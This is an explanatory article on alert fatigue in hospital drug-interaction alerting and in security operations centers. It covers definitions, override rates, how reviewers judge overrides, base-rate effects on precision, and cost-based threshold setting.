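# Alert fatigue in clinical decision support and security operations centers

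## What are these alerts, and what is alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to warnings, which most writers blame on too many warnings or too many useless ones. The term is common in medicine and computer security. Hospitals run clinical decision support (CDS), software in electronic health records that gives clinicians warnings or advice, often while they enter an order. Companies and governments run security operations centers (SOCs), teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and respond to them. In both settings, people dismiss most of the warnings they see, including some that turn out to matter.

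An alert is a warning that software shows a person, who must decide whether to act on it. A flag is a mark that software puts on an item, such as a piece of an AI system's output, to send it to a human reviewer.

### A drug alert, from order to override

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient open to clots and too much causes bleeding, so doctors track its effect with a blood test called the international normalized ratio (INR). For most patients the INR should be between 2 and 3, according to a 2021 study of warfarin-type drugs, *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, and it needs close monitoring whenever the patient's other medicines change. Antibiotics often cause problems. Most of the antimicrobial drugs covered in a 2023 review, *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, interfere with the enzymes that break warfarin down, which raises the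 INR. Above 3.5, the risk of serious bleeding, including inside the skull, increases.

Suppose a doctor orders warfarin for a patient who already takes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that interacts with it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes one system that checks such orders, used at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. As the doctor enters the order, the software pairs the new drug with each of the patient's current medicines and checks the pairs against about 5,000 interaction rules. The rules came from commercial suppliers, and a committee reviewed them and over the years removed many that produced false alerts. If a rule covers the pair, the doctor sees a drug-drug interaction alert, a warning that two drugs ordered for the same patient may be harmful together.

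The system has three levels of severity. At level 1, for life-threatening combinations, the doctor cannot continue without stopping one of the drugs. This is a hard stop, which blocks the action until someone takes a further step (in some hospitals, a call to the pharmacy). Level 3 alerts, for milder interactions, appear on the screen without interrupting anyone. Warfarin with this antibiotic is level 2, for interactions likely to cause serious injury. A box appears with a recommendation and a link to reference text, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert.

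Overriding an alert means continuing with the order despite it. In this system, a doctor must first pick a reason from a short list (will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternative, other), and can order follow-up blood tests at the same time. Of the 496 overrides that Slight and colleagues sampled, 14 involved warfarin and this type of antibiotic.

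Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The patient may need both drugs, and a doctor who lowers the warfarin dose and orders an early INR test has dealt with the danger the alert was about. Researchers call an override appropriate if expert reviewers later judge it to have been right, and that judgment depends a good deal on how they review it. The panel in the Harvard study looked first at the drugs themselves. It classed an override as inappropriate if the pair was too dangerous to combine, such as the anticoagulant dabigatran with the antifungal ketoconazole, and classed most of the others as appropriate. Only afterwards did a pharmacist read the charts to see whether the doctors had done what they said they would, such as ordering an INR test within three weeks for a warfarin patient they had promised to monitor. An override could therefore count as appropriate even if the promised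 test was never done.

Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, judged overrides by the doctor's reasoning, whereas the Harvard panel looked at the drugs. In her view, an override can be correct by accident but still unjustified, because the doctor relied on a rule that was wrong or did not fit the patient. She was a project leader for electronic prescribing at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, and took up the subject after doctors there admitted to her that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

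Neither standard measures harm. Harm to a patient caused by a medicine is called an adverse drug event. Many wrong overrides presumably lead to no such event, and van der Sijs's literature review found that the adverse drug events that did follow overrides were not always preventable.

### A security alert, from sensor to analyst

A security alert might start when an employee downloads a file to a laptop on a company network. A sensor on the laptop, a program that records activity and compares it with known signs of attack, finds that the file matches a malware pattern and raises an alert. The alert joins a queue in the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers records from sensors across the organisation and also raises alerts based on its own rules.

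The people who work through the queue belong to the SOC, which MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually divide the work. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, sorting them by urgency and deciding which ones to investigate. Tier 2 analysts investigate those alerts, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

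A tier 1 analyst who picks up the malware alert can either close it or escalate it for deeper analysis (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026). She first searches the SIEM to see whether the file ran, whether the laptop then contacted an address it had never contacted before, and whether other machines have the same file. The file may be a legitimate administrator's tool that resembles malware, in which case she closes the alert and takes the next one.

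In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, even a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident is something that actually or imminently endangers information or the systems that hold it, or that breaks the law or security policy. Telling whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further analysis, and analysts spend much of their day on it.

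The doctor set off the alert herself, knows the patient, and must answer the box before she can finish the order, whereas the analyst did nothing to cause the alert, may know nothing about the laptop or its owner, and can leave the alert where it is. "Dismissed" therefore has a broader meaning in a SOC than it does for a pop-up box in a hospital. It can mean that an analyst closed an alert after a proper look, closed it after a glance, or never opened it. Both fields also use suppression, which stops a type of alert from being shown to people, so suppressed alerts are never seen or dismissed.

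### Four words for the quality of a detector

Every alert comes from a detector, the rule or pattern that raised it. People in both fields judge detectors by the same few measures, though the names sometimes differ.

| Term | Drug orders | Files on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all orders that really are dangerous | Share of all scanned files that really are malware |
| Sensitivity | Share of dangerous orders that set off an alert | Share of malware files that set off an alert |
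| False positive rate | Share of harmless orders that set off an alert | Share of harmless files that set off an alert |
| Precision | Share of alerts that concern a dangerous order | Share of alerts that concern real malware |

Medical papers usually call precision the positive predictive value, and many report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. A low false positive rate means that few harmless items set off an alert, though readers often take it to mean that few alerts are false. The share of alerts that are false is one minus precision, and a detector can have a good false positive rate but poor precision, or the reverse.

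### What counts as alert fatigue

Van der Sijs found only one existing definition of alert fatigue. Peterson had defined it as the mental state that results when too many alerts use up time and mental energy, which can lead people to ignore important alerts along with unimportant ones. Van der Sijs made two changes. She applied "too much" to the time and energy that alerts consume instead of the number of alerts, because doctors complained more about useless alerts than about many alerts. She also replaced "ignored" with "unjustifiably overridden", partly because the doctors she studied more often glanced at an alert than missed it altogether, and partly because a justified override is not a problem. *On the alert*, a 2013 paper from a European workshop, used almost the same definition and said that overrides "may be a symptom" of alert fatigue.

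A definition like this includes a cause (burdensome alerts), a state of mind, and a consequence (bad overrides). Showing that a hospital has alert fatigue would require evidence of all three. Hospital software mostly logs cruder data: how many alerts appeared and how many of them people overrode.

Some writers define alert fatigue partly by how often clinicians override alerts. A 2026 narrative review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, lists two dimensions of alert fatigue, elevated override rates and a shift from deliberate thought to mental shortcuts. By this definition, doctors who correctly override worthless alerts show one of the two dimensions even if they are not fatigued. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues had already called the concept poorly defined in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on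 alert fatigue* (2017). They separated two things it might refer to, overload from too much work and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals. Some described failing to notice alerts, some described clicking through them by habit, and others were worn down by the effort of working out what an alert required them to do. Newton and colleagues conclude that fatigue comes in degrees and that counts of overrides cannot capture it. A quick dismissal does not necessarily indicate fatigue, since many of the doctors recognised an alert from its title or colour, cancelled it at once, and did not feel fatigued by it. Interviews with 20 volunteers cannot show how common these experiences are.

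Researchers are far from agreeing on how to define alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched systematic reviews, where they expected to find a working definition, meaning explicit criteria by which a study could decide that alert fatigue was present. Only one of the 22 reviews they included had one, a 2017 review by Kane-Gill and colleagues, and it simply used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The others reported measures without saying how these related to fatigue. Twelve of the 22 reported how many alerts appeared, ten reported override rates, ten reported acceptance rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, also found high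 override rates and no consistent measure of fatigue, and they too call for a standard definition.

Ray and colleagues think that comparing override rates across types of alert can give some evidence about fatigue. If doctors have stopped engaging with alerts in general, they will override allergy, dose and interaction warnings at about the same high rate. The type with the most relevant alerts will then have the most inappropriate overrides, because more of its alerts deserved a response. If the rates differ, doctors are still telling the types apart, and a bad override looks more like a misjudgement about that type. Their example is a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, in which override rates varied a lot by type. Drug-drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though not the highest rate of overrides. Ray and colleagues take this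 to suggest that prescribers underrated interaction alerts in particular, or that the alerts were badly designed.

Narrowing the rules so that fewer useless alerts appear makes sense when doctors are fatigued. But if they underrate one type of alert, narrower rules may do little and may remove alerts that somebody needed, so it would be better to show more clearly how severe the interaction is.

Comparing override rates across alert types is a weaker diagnostic than it looks, though. One of Newton's interviewees described the job as "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel" (heart tracings and advance care directives). That doctor can tell the types apart but has stopped thinking about any of them. Such habits could produce different override rates for different types without any fresh judgement. Equal rates are ambiguous too, because doctors would be right to override every type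 equally often if every type were equally useless.

The measure that Ray and colleagues propose avoids this problem by following people over time. They define alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other things that affect how people engage with alerts. The fall must be sustained so that a heavy month on the ward does not count. A doctor who never understood a certain alert should not count either, because their response rate has not fallen. Ray and colleagues say the idea is hypothetical and needs testing.

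It would also take a lot of work, because someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate, which few studies do. The judging has to start before the alerts pile up, to give a baseline. A doctor who arrives from another hospital with her clicking habits already formed has no such baseline. Attention may also not decline steadily. Some of Newton's interviewees became careful again after a mistake and then slid back.

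Security researchers also have a formal definition, which combines the same elements. Ndichu and colleagues say that alert fatigue emerges when at least one of three quantities passes a limit set by the site: the share of alerts on which nobody reached a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. Only the third measures a decline in a person's performance. It is close to the measure Ray and colleagues want, but over hours instead of months. The share of undecided alerts can pass its limit because the team is too small, even if every analyst is wide awake.

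Suppose three doctors override the same warfarin alert on the same morning, and all choose "will monitor as recommended". The first has cut the dose and ordered an INR test for Thursday. The second wrongly believes that this antibiotic is safe with warfarin as long as the course is short, and sees no hurry about the test. The third did not read the alert. The log holds three identical entries, and a SOC's record of closed malware alerts can hide the same differences. A reviewer with access to the charts could identify the first doctor, but to tell the other two apart she would need to look at their earlier responses or ask them. A count or rate of dismissed alerts therefore doesn't show whether the people who dismissed them were tired, mistaken or right.

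## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is good?

Most alerts are false, so people are often right to dismiss them. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when real problems are rare, because a small error rate across many harmless cases can produce more false alerts than there are real problems to detect.

Suppose the doctors at a hospital enter 100,000 drug orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The software that checks the orders has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it alerts on 90 of the dangerous orders and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, about 1.8%, concern a dangerous order. If the doctors overrode every alert without reading it, they would be right about 98% of the time but would let those 90 dangerous orders through.

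The same calculation works as a formula. With b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance that a dangerous order sets off an alert into the chance that an alert concerns a dangerous order. The top line is the share of all orders that are dangerous and set off an alert (0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009). The bottom line adds the share that are harmless but set one off (0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.05), which is more than fifty times as large as the dangerous share.

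Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the software caught all 100 dangerous orders, precision would rise only to 2.0%. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could produce no more than 90 false ones. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% (one in 20 harmless orders) to about 0.09% (one in 1,100).

Precision also depends on how common real problems are where the detector is used. If one order in 100 were dangerous, the same software would have a precision of 15%. Developers often test detectors on data with a much higher share of real problems. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, mentions a test set in which 40% of the items were attacks. On such a set, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 92%, which its developers could honestly report.

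Erbacher, who works at the US Army Research Laboratory, also objects to judging detectors by accuracy, the share of all items they classify correctly. In the hospital example, software that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate, while the software that catches 90 dangerous orders would be 95% accurate. He found that security researchers also define "false alarm rate" differently. Some divide the false alerts by the number of harmless items, which would give the hospital's software a rate of 5%, and others divide them by the number of alerts, which would give 98%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision together with recall, another name for sensitivity, and discussing false positives in relation to the base rate so that readers can see how much work they would create.

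Nobody knows the base rate for drug interactions with any confidence. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that studies usually count how many patients have a combination listed in an interaction database, and few check whether anyone was harmed. It cites a review in which the share of hospital patients with an interaction that had observable effects ranged from 1% to 64%. The 100 dangerous orders in the example are therefore only an illustration.

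### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People tend to look at a test's low error rate and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied the idea to software that watches computers for break-ins. A fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), opens with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

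He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day, which log what users and programs did. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, an average he took from an earlier study of intrusions on one operating system. So 20 records in a million show traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records into "events" of ten gives the same rate, with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day.

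If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly alerts on one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alerts are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. But if it wrongly alerts on one harmless event in 1,000, there are about 100 false alerts a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alerts are real even if it catches every intrusion. Missing 30% of intrusions therefore lowers the share of real alerts by eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in the false positive rate lowers it by 64. Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that a detector at this site would need a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

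Few detectors of the time came near Axelsson's target. In the published tests he reviewed, several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Anomaly detectors, which alert on behaviour that is unusual for a user or machine, did worst. The best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack, came close to the target in an evaluation sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, but US export restrictions prevented Axelsson from examining the data himself. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh later criticised the evaluators for publishing little about how they had validated their test data, and thought some of their methods might have biased the results.

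Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a proportional increase in intrusions. Erbacher's review supports this prediction, finding that over nearly twenty years false positive rates fell by at most a factor of ten while the volume of data grew by much more.

The conclusion depends heavily on what counts as one event. Axelsson chose ten records partly for convenience and said that a better study would use different units for different detectors and attacks. For example, a thief using a stolen account could leave far more than ten records. Erbacher counted packets, the small pieces in which data crosses a network. He calculated that a detector that wrongly alerts on 0.37% of packets would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day (a 2011 figure). At 12 alerts per analyst per hour,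 the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. That rules out showing people an alert for every suspicious packet, but it overstates the work if software groups the packets first, because thousands of them may belong to one connection that an analyst needs to look at only once. Erbacher says that the problem is smaller for whole sessions, and he suggests removing repeated alerts.

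Drug checking has the same complication, because the software compares pairs of drugs while doctors think about orders. When a doctor adds a medicine for a patient who already takes 12, the software checks 12 new pairs. If it wrongly alerts on 0.4% of harmless pairs, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly alert on nearly 5% of such orders.

Axelsson acknowledged that his other inputs were also guesses. He had little information about the number of attempted intrusions, and he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. He assumed that a security officer would tolerate half of the alarms being false, which seemed generous to him. The evidence on tolerance came from power stations, paper mills and ships, since nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff.

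### Where to set the threshold

Many detectors give each item a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also adds false alerts. Axelsson illustrates this with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold.

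The curve shows the available settings, and choosing among them requires some idea of what mistakes cost. Let m be the cost of missing a real problem and c the cost of checking a false alert. If an alert has a probability p of being real, ignoring it costs pm on average and checking it costs (1 − p)c. Checking is the cheaper choice when p is above

break-even precision = c / (c + m)

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless check, the break-even precision is 1/501, or about 0.2%, and the hospital's software is well worth having even though 98% of its alerts are false. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the break-even precision is 4.8% and doctors would be better off without the software. These figures count only the harm from mistakes. Including the time spent checking real alerts would lower each multiple by 1, to 499 and 19.

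The table adds two settings, with invented figures, to the example of 100,000 orders. The strict setting has 60% sensitivity and a 0.2% false positive rate, and the loose one has 98% and 20%. The unit of cost is one needless check.

| Setting | Dangerous orders caught | False alerts | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs 20 checks | Total cost if a miss costs 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
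| No alerts | 0 | 0 | none | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Strict | 60 | 200 | 23% | 1,000 | 20,200 |
| Middle | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 5,195 | 9,995 |
| Loose | 98 | 19,980 | 0.5% | 20,020 | 20,980 |

If one missed dangerous order is as bad as 500 false alerts, alerts break even at a precision of about 0.2%. The loose setting is above that overall and is much better than having no alerts, but it is much worse than the middle setting. Only eight of the roughly 15,000 alerts it adds are for dangerous orders, a precision of about 0.05%. A hospital should therefore lower the threshold only as long as the extra alerts, taken by themselves, stay above the break-even precision.

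*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) uses the same relation in reverse to work out how people weigh mistakes. A man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If his threshold were 50%, he would be treating them as equally bad. A security team that required half of all its alerts to be real would likewise be treating a missed intrusion and a wasted check as equally bad, if the harms of those mistakes were its only consideration.

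Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, rejected fixed targets for false alarms, including Axelsson's, for similar reasons. They assumed that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. They applied this to a detector similar to one from the DARPA evaluation, whose simulated traffic contained 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. Of the detector's five settings, the most sensitive had the lowest expected cost. It caught 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.015%, which is 15 times Axelsson's target, and about three in four of its alerts were false. The best policy would be to ignore every alert if intrusions were rarer than about 7 in 100 million sessions, and to treat every session as an intrusion if they were more common than about 7 in 1,000.

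In Ulvila and Gaffney's model, however, the administrator handles the last alert of the day as carefully as the first. Axelsson thought that low precision would teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to check. If he is right, each false alert also makes people a little less likely to respond to the next real one. Including this effect in c raises the break-even precision by an amount that neither paper could measure. Staff numbers also limit the choice of threshold, since a threshold that is correct by calculation is no use if it produces more alerts than staff have time to open.

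*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands in attacks that use legitimate tools already on the victim's computer. The detector produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. They warned against tightening the model further because they thought it better for analysts to sift through false alerts than to miss an attack. Whether a company should follow that advice depends on its costs and on whether it has enough analysts.

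A detector can improve on this trade-off only with new information. If the hospital ran a second program with the same error rates but independent mistakes, and showed an alert only when both agreed, it would catch 81 dangerous orders with about 250 false alerts, a precision of 24%. Ulvila and Gaffney likewise found that adding a second, identical but independent detector cut the expected cost to less than a third, though their best policy was to respond when either detector raised an alarm. Real detectors often use the same data and make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

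### Correct alerts that are no use

Many alerts are true as general statements about two drugs but don't help with the particular patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. The researchers checked 160 patients in four departments, one to three days after admission, and found 1,799 alerts. Two pharmacists independently reviewed 647 of these, which were all the alerts the software classed as severe and all its warnings about duplicate prescriptions. They judged whether each alert was correct and, if so, whether it mattered for that patient.

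The content was wrong in 112 alerts (17%). Twenty-two of those warned against low-dose aspirin in patients with poor kidney function. Another 430 alerts (66%) were correct but irrelevant to the patient, and 105 (16%) were correct and relevant. The software's precision was therefore 83% or 16%, depending on whether a "real problem" means a genuine interaction or one that the patient's doctor needs to deal with.

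Most of the irrelevant alerts appeared because the software used too little information. It warned about the diabetes drug sitagliptin in patients with weak kidneys even when the doctor had already reduced the dose, because it did not check the dose. It warned about calcium taken with the thyroid hormone levothyroxine even if the patient took them at different times of day. A better threshold would not fix this, because the software does not use the facts that separate a useful alert from a useless one. AHRQ (2023), the US agency for research on healthcare quality, published results from a project that wrote rules to account for the patient's circumstances in eight interactions. The rules would have filtered out 1,584 alerts, 52.4% of those in question.

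The Erlangen figure of 16% could be too low or too high for other hospitals. The share of correct alerts that were relevant ranged from 9% to 41% between departments. The reviewers looked at a list that doctors can open on request, and the doctors had probably already acted on some of the warnings that also appear as pop-ups, such as those about allergies. The pharmacists' standard was also strict in places. They counted a warning about taking candesartan with spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels, as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. But potassium that is normal on the second day in hospital can be high by the sixth, and the alert is partly meant to get someone to keep measuring it.

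Security teams have a similar problem. *Why I'm Not Sold on Machine Learning in Autonomous Security*, by the security company ForAllSecure, distinguishes attacks from intrusions, which are attacks that succeed. A detector that reports a port sweep, in which a program tries a machine's network connections one after another to see which are open, has made no mistake. But the sweep doesn't compromise anything by itself, and an analyst can seldom do anything useful about it. A detector can therefore be very precise at detecting attacks, which are common, but very imprecise at detecting intrusions, which are rare.

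### Why suppliers over-warn

Hospitals mostly buy their interaction rules, and the suppliers have reasons to include too many. One is that it is hard to decide which interactions to leave out. The developers of Sfinx, an interaction database used by most electronic health record systems in Sweden and Finland, tried to be restrictive to avoid alert fatigue. Sfinx still lists more than 20,000 drug pairs, and its developers report in *Development and pilot testing of PHARAO* that they often found it difficult to define the limits. In contrast, *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* mentions a list of 15 severe interactions that researchers distilled from several commercial databases.

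Suppliers also worry about being sued. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, a 2012 law review article by Ridgely and Greenberg, reports that suppliers' lawyers were warning them that a missing interaction could lead to a claim. The suppliers responded with lists that Ridgely and Greenberg call "massively over-inclusive", and with contracts that stop hospitals from changing a warning's severity level. In *Clinical decision support systems could be modified*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2011) also found that suppliers restrict changes because they fear liability if a hospital removes a warning that would have prevented an error.

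The break-even formula shows why this leads to so many alerts. A supplier that leaves out an interaction risks a lawsuit, so its m is large. The time doctors spend on a useless warning costs the supplier almost nothing, so its c is close to zero. The precision at which a warning is worth including is therefore also close to zero. The hospital has to accept the supplier's threshold, and its doctors lose time to the false alerts.

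The legal risk seems to have been small, at least in the United States when Ridgely and Greenberg studied it. They searched a national database of verdicts and settlements and found perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against doctors over drug interactions, compared with more than 10,000 results for medical malpractice in general. No court had yet applied product liability rules to computer software. But fear of lawsuits does not depend only on how many there are. They cite the death of Libby Zion in a New York hospital in the 1980s, which led to a lawsuit over an alleged drug interaction. The case set no legal precedent, but the controversy changed the working hours of trainee doctors across the country. They also point out that over-warning might not protect suppliers. A patient's lawyer could argue that so many warnings make the software useless for safety, and that this is a design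 defect.

Suppliers of security rules have a technical reason to write them broadly. A signature that matches one exact version of an attack produces few false alerts, but attackers can obtain commercial products, study the signatures and change the attack slightly. A more general signature still catches the altered version but, as Axelsson noted, also flags more harmless activity.

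## How often do clinicians override drug alerts, and does it harm patients?

Clinicians override about four in five drug-drug interaction alerts. Expert reviewers usually judge most of those overrides to be right. Patients are harmed more often after the wrong overrides, but controlled studies have not shown that interaction alerts reduce harm overall.

The figure of four in five comes from O'Sullivan and colleagues, who pooled published override rates and found an average of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in single studies ran from 55.4% to 95.7%. The confidence interval shows only how precisely the studies estimate the average, so many hospitals' rates will fall outside it. The review is a preprint that was submitted to JMIR Human Factors in November 2025, and no journal version seems to have been published.

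### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread arises because the studies counted different kinds of alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts, including warnings about allergies, doses and kidney function. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the studies they list.

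| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

(The review's abstract gives 95% as the upper limit for appropriate interaction overrides, but none of the studies it lists is above 84%.)

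Hospitals also use different alert rules. McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016), in *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, found no common standard even for the interactions that hospitals treat as most important. When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one of the two Harvard teaching hospitals in the study by Slight and colleagues, replaced its own record system with a commercial one in May 2015, it lost the rules its staff had pruned and got about five times as many alerts.

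Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues list come from the hospital's intensive care units, one from before the change and one from after. Doctors overrode 56% of interaction alerts in 2009–2011 and 92% in 2016–2017. The share of overrides that were appropriate hardly changed (84% before, 82% after), even though doctors had more useless alerts to dismiss. If those shares held for all interaction alerts, wrong overrides rose from about 9% of alerts to about 17%. Extra useless alerts cannot explain that rise, because they would lower the percentage of alerts wrongly overridden. The rise would fit a general decline in responsiveness as alerts multiply, the effect Ancker and colleagues investigated. But the later study reviewed only selected kinds of interaction, and the new system showed its alerts when doctors signed an order, whereas the old one showed them during ordering.

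Researchers also disagree about what counts as an override. Most use logs and count an override when the order goes ahead unchanged. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, checked the logs against patients' records in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, where alerts appear as text beside the order and need no response. An earlier study of the same department used logs alone and found an override rate of 61.9%. Park and colleagues also counted an override if the doctor dropped the order but prescribed the same thing for the same patient within 48 hours, and they found a rate of 92.9%.

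Part of that jump has other causes. Park and colleagues chose 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its supplier of rules between the two studies. A better measure of the effect comes from within their sample, where the log showed 182 alerts as heeded. The researchers read the records and found that at least 155 of those were overrides. Studies that use only logs may therefore understate override rates by a wide margin, at least where doctors can easily re-enter the order.

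### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

In most studies, a panel of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and its members' experience. Reviewers then compare each override, and any reason the doctor gave, with the criteria and the patient's chart. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers usually agreed closely, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

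Reviewers who agree closely are applying the criteria in the same way, but the criteria may still be wrong, and they vary a great deal between studies. The Harvard panel approved 68% of the interaction overrides in its sample. In another outpatient study, covering the same three years and involving many of the same researchers, reviewers approved only 12%. The 0% in the table is a special case because that study looked only at overrides where the doctor gave "inaccurate warning" as the reason.

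In the Harvard study, the share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on whether the chart must support the doctor's reason. Doctors there received 24,849 interaction alerts over three years and overrode 14,966 of them. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 of these overrides, and their panel judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate, mostly because the two drugs could be combined with care. A pharmacist then read the charts of those 338 patients and could confirm the reason the doctor had picked, or that the doctor had acted on it, in only 214 cases. Doctors who had said they would monitor the patient ordered the test in time in 43 of 121 cases. If an override counted as appropriate only when the chart supported the reason, the share would fall to 43%.

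The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, out of 1,718, so neither percentage describes a typical doctor at those practices. The practices also used a pruned set of rules, which gave doctors fewer alerts that they could correctly ignore. A hospital that uses a supplier's full list would probably have a higher share of appropriate overrides, even if its doctors were no more careful.

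Charts are also incomplete. If a doctor phones the patient or asks another clinic to do the blood test but doesn't record it, the reviewer will conclude that nobody followed up. A reviewer may also credit a doctor with a reason the doctor never considered. In 80 of the Harvard overrides, the doctor had chosen "other" and typed no explanation. The pharmacist found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. A reviewer can't tell from the chart whether the doctor had that reason in mind or overrode the alert without reading it.

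The reasons that doctors pick from a list when they override an alert add little. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the available reasons commit the doctor to a future action, such as lowering a dose, which the doctor must remember to do separately. Other staff often cannot see the reason, so nobody else is likely to notice if the doctor forgets.

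Agreement between reviewers can be much weaker than in the studies Poly and colleagues collected. When a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse in Seoul reviewed cases independently, their kappa was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant to the patient and 0.28 on whether the doctor who received it had responded appropriately. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases belong in one category, as they did here, so the reviewers may have disagreed less often than those values suggest. Still, the judgement is less clear-cut than a single percentage implies.

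The Seoul study also shows why a high rate of appropriate responses is weak evidence that doctors are careful. Park and colleagues judged that doctors responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts (92.4%), but only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Assuming it is right to override an irrelevant alert, a doctor who overrode all 382 without reading them would have been right about 354 times. Doctors responded appropriately to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. This result is based on few alerts and may not apply to interaction alerts, which the sample left out.

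### Harm after overrides in intensive care

The most detailed evidence on harm comes from the later of the two intensive care studies at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Between July 2016 and April 2017, the software in six units raised 24,231 alerts of five types (dose, allergy, interaction, kidney function and drugs risky for older patients), and staff overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers followed patients after 2,448 of these overrides to see whether harm occurred. They included only kinds of alert that a pilot study had identified as frequent or potentially severe.

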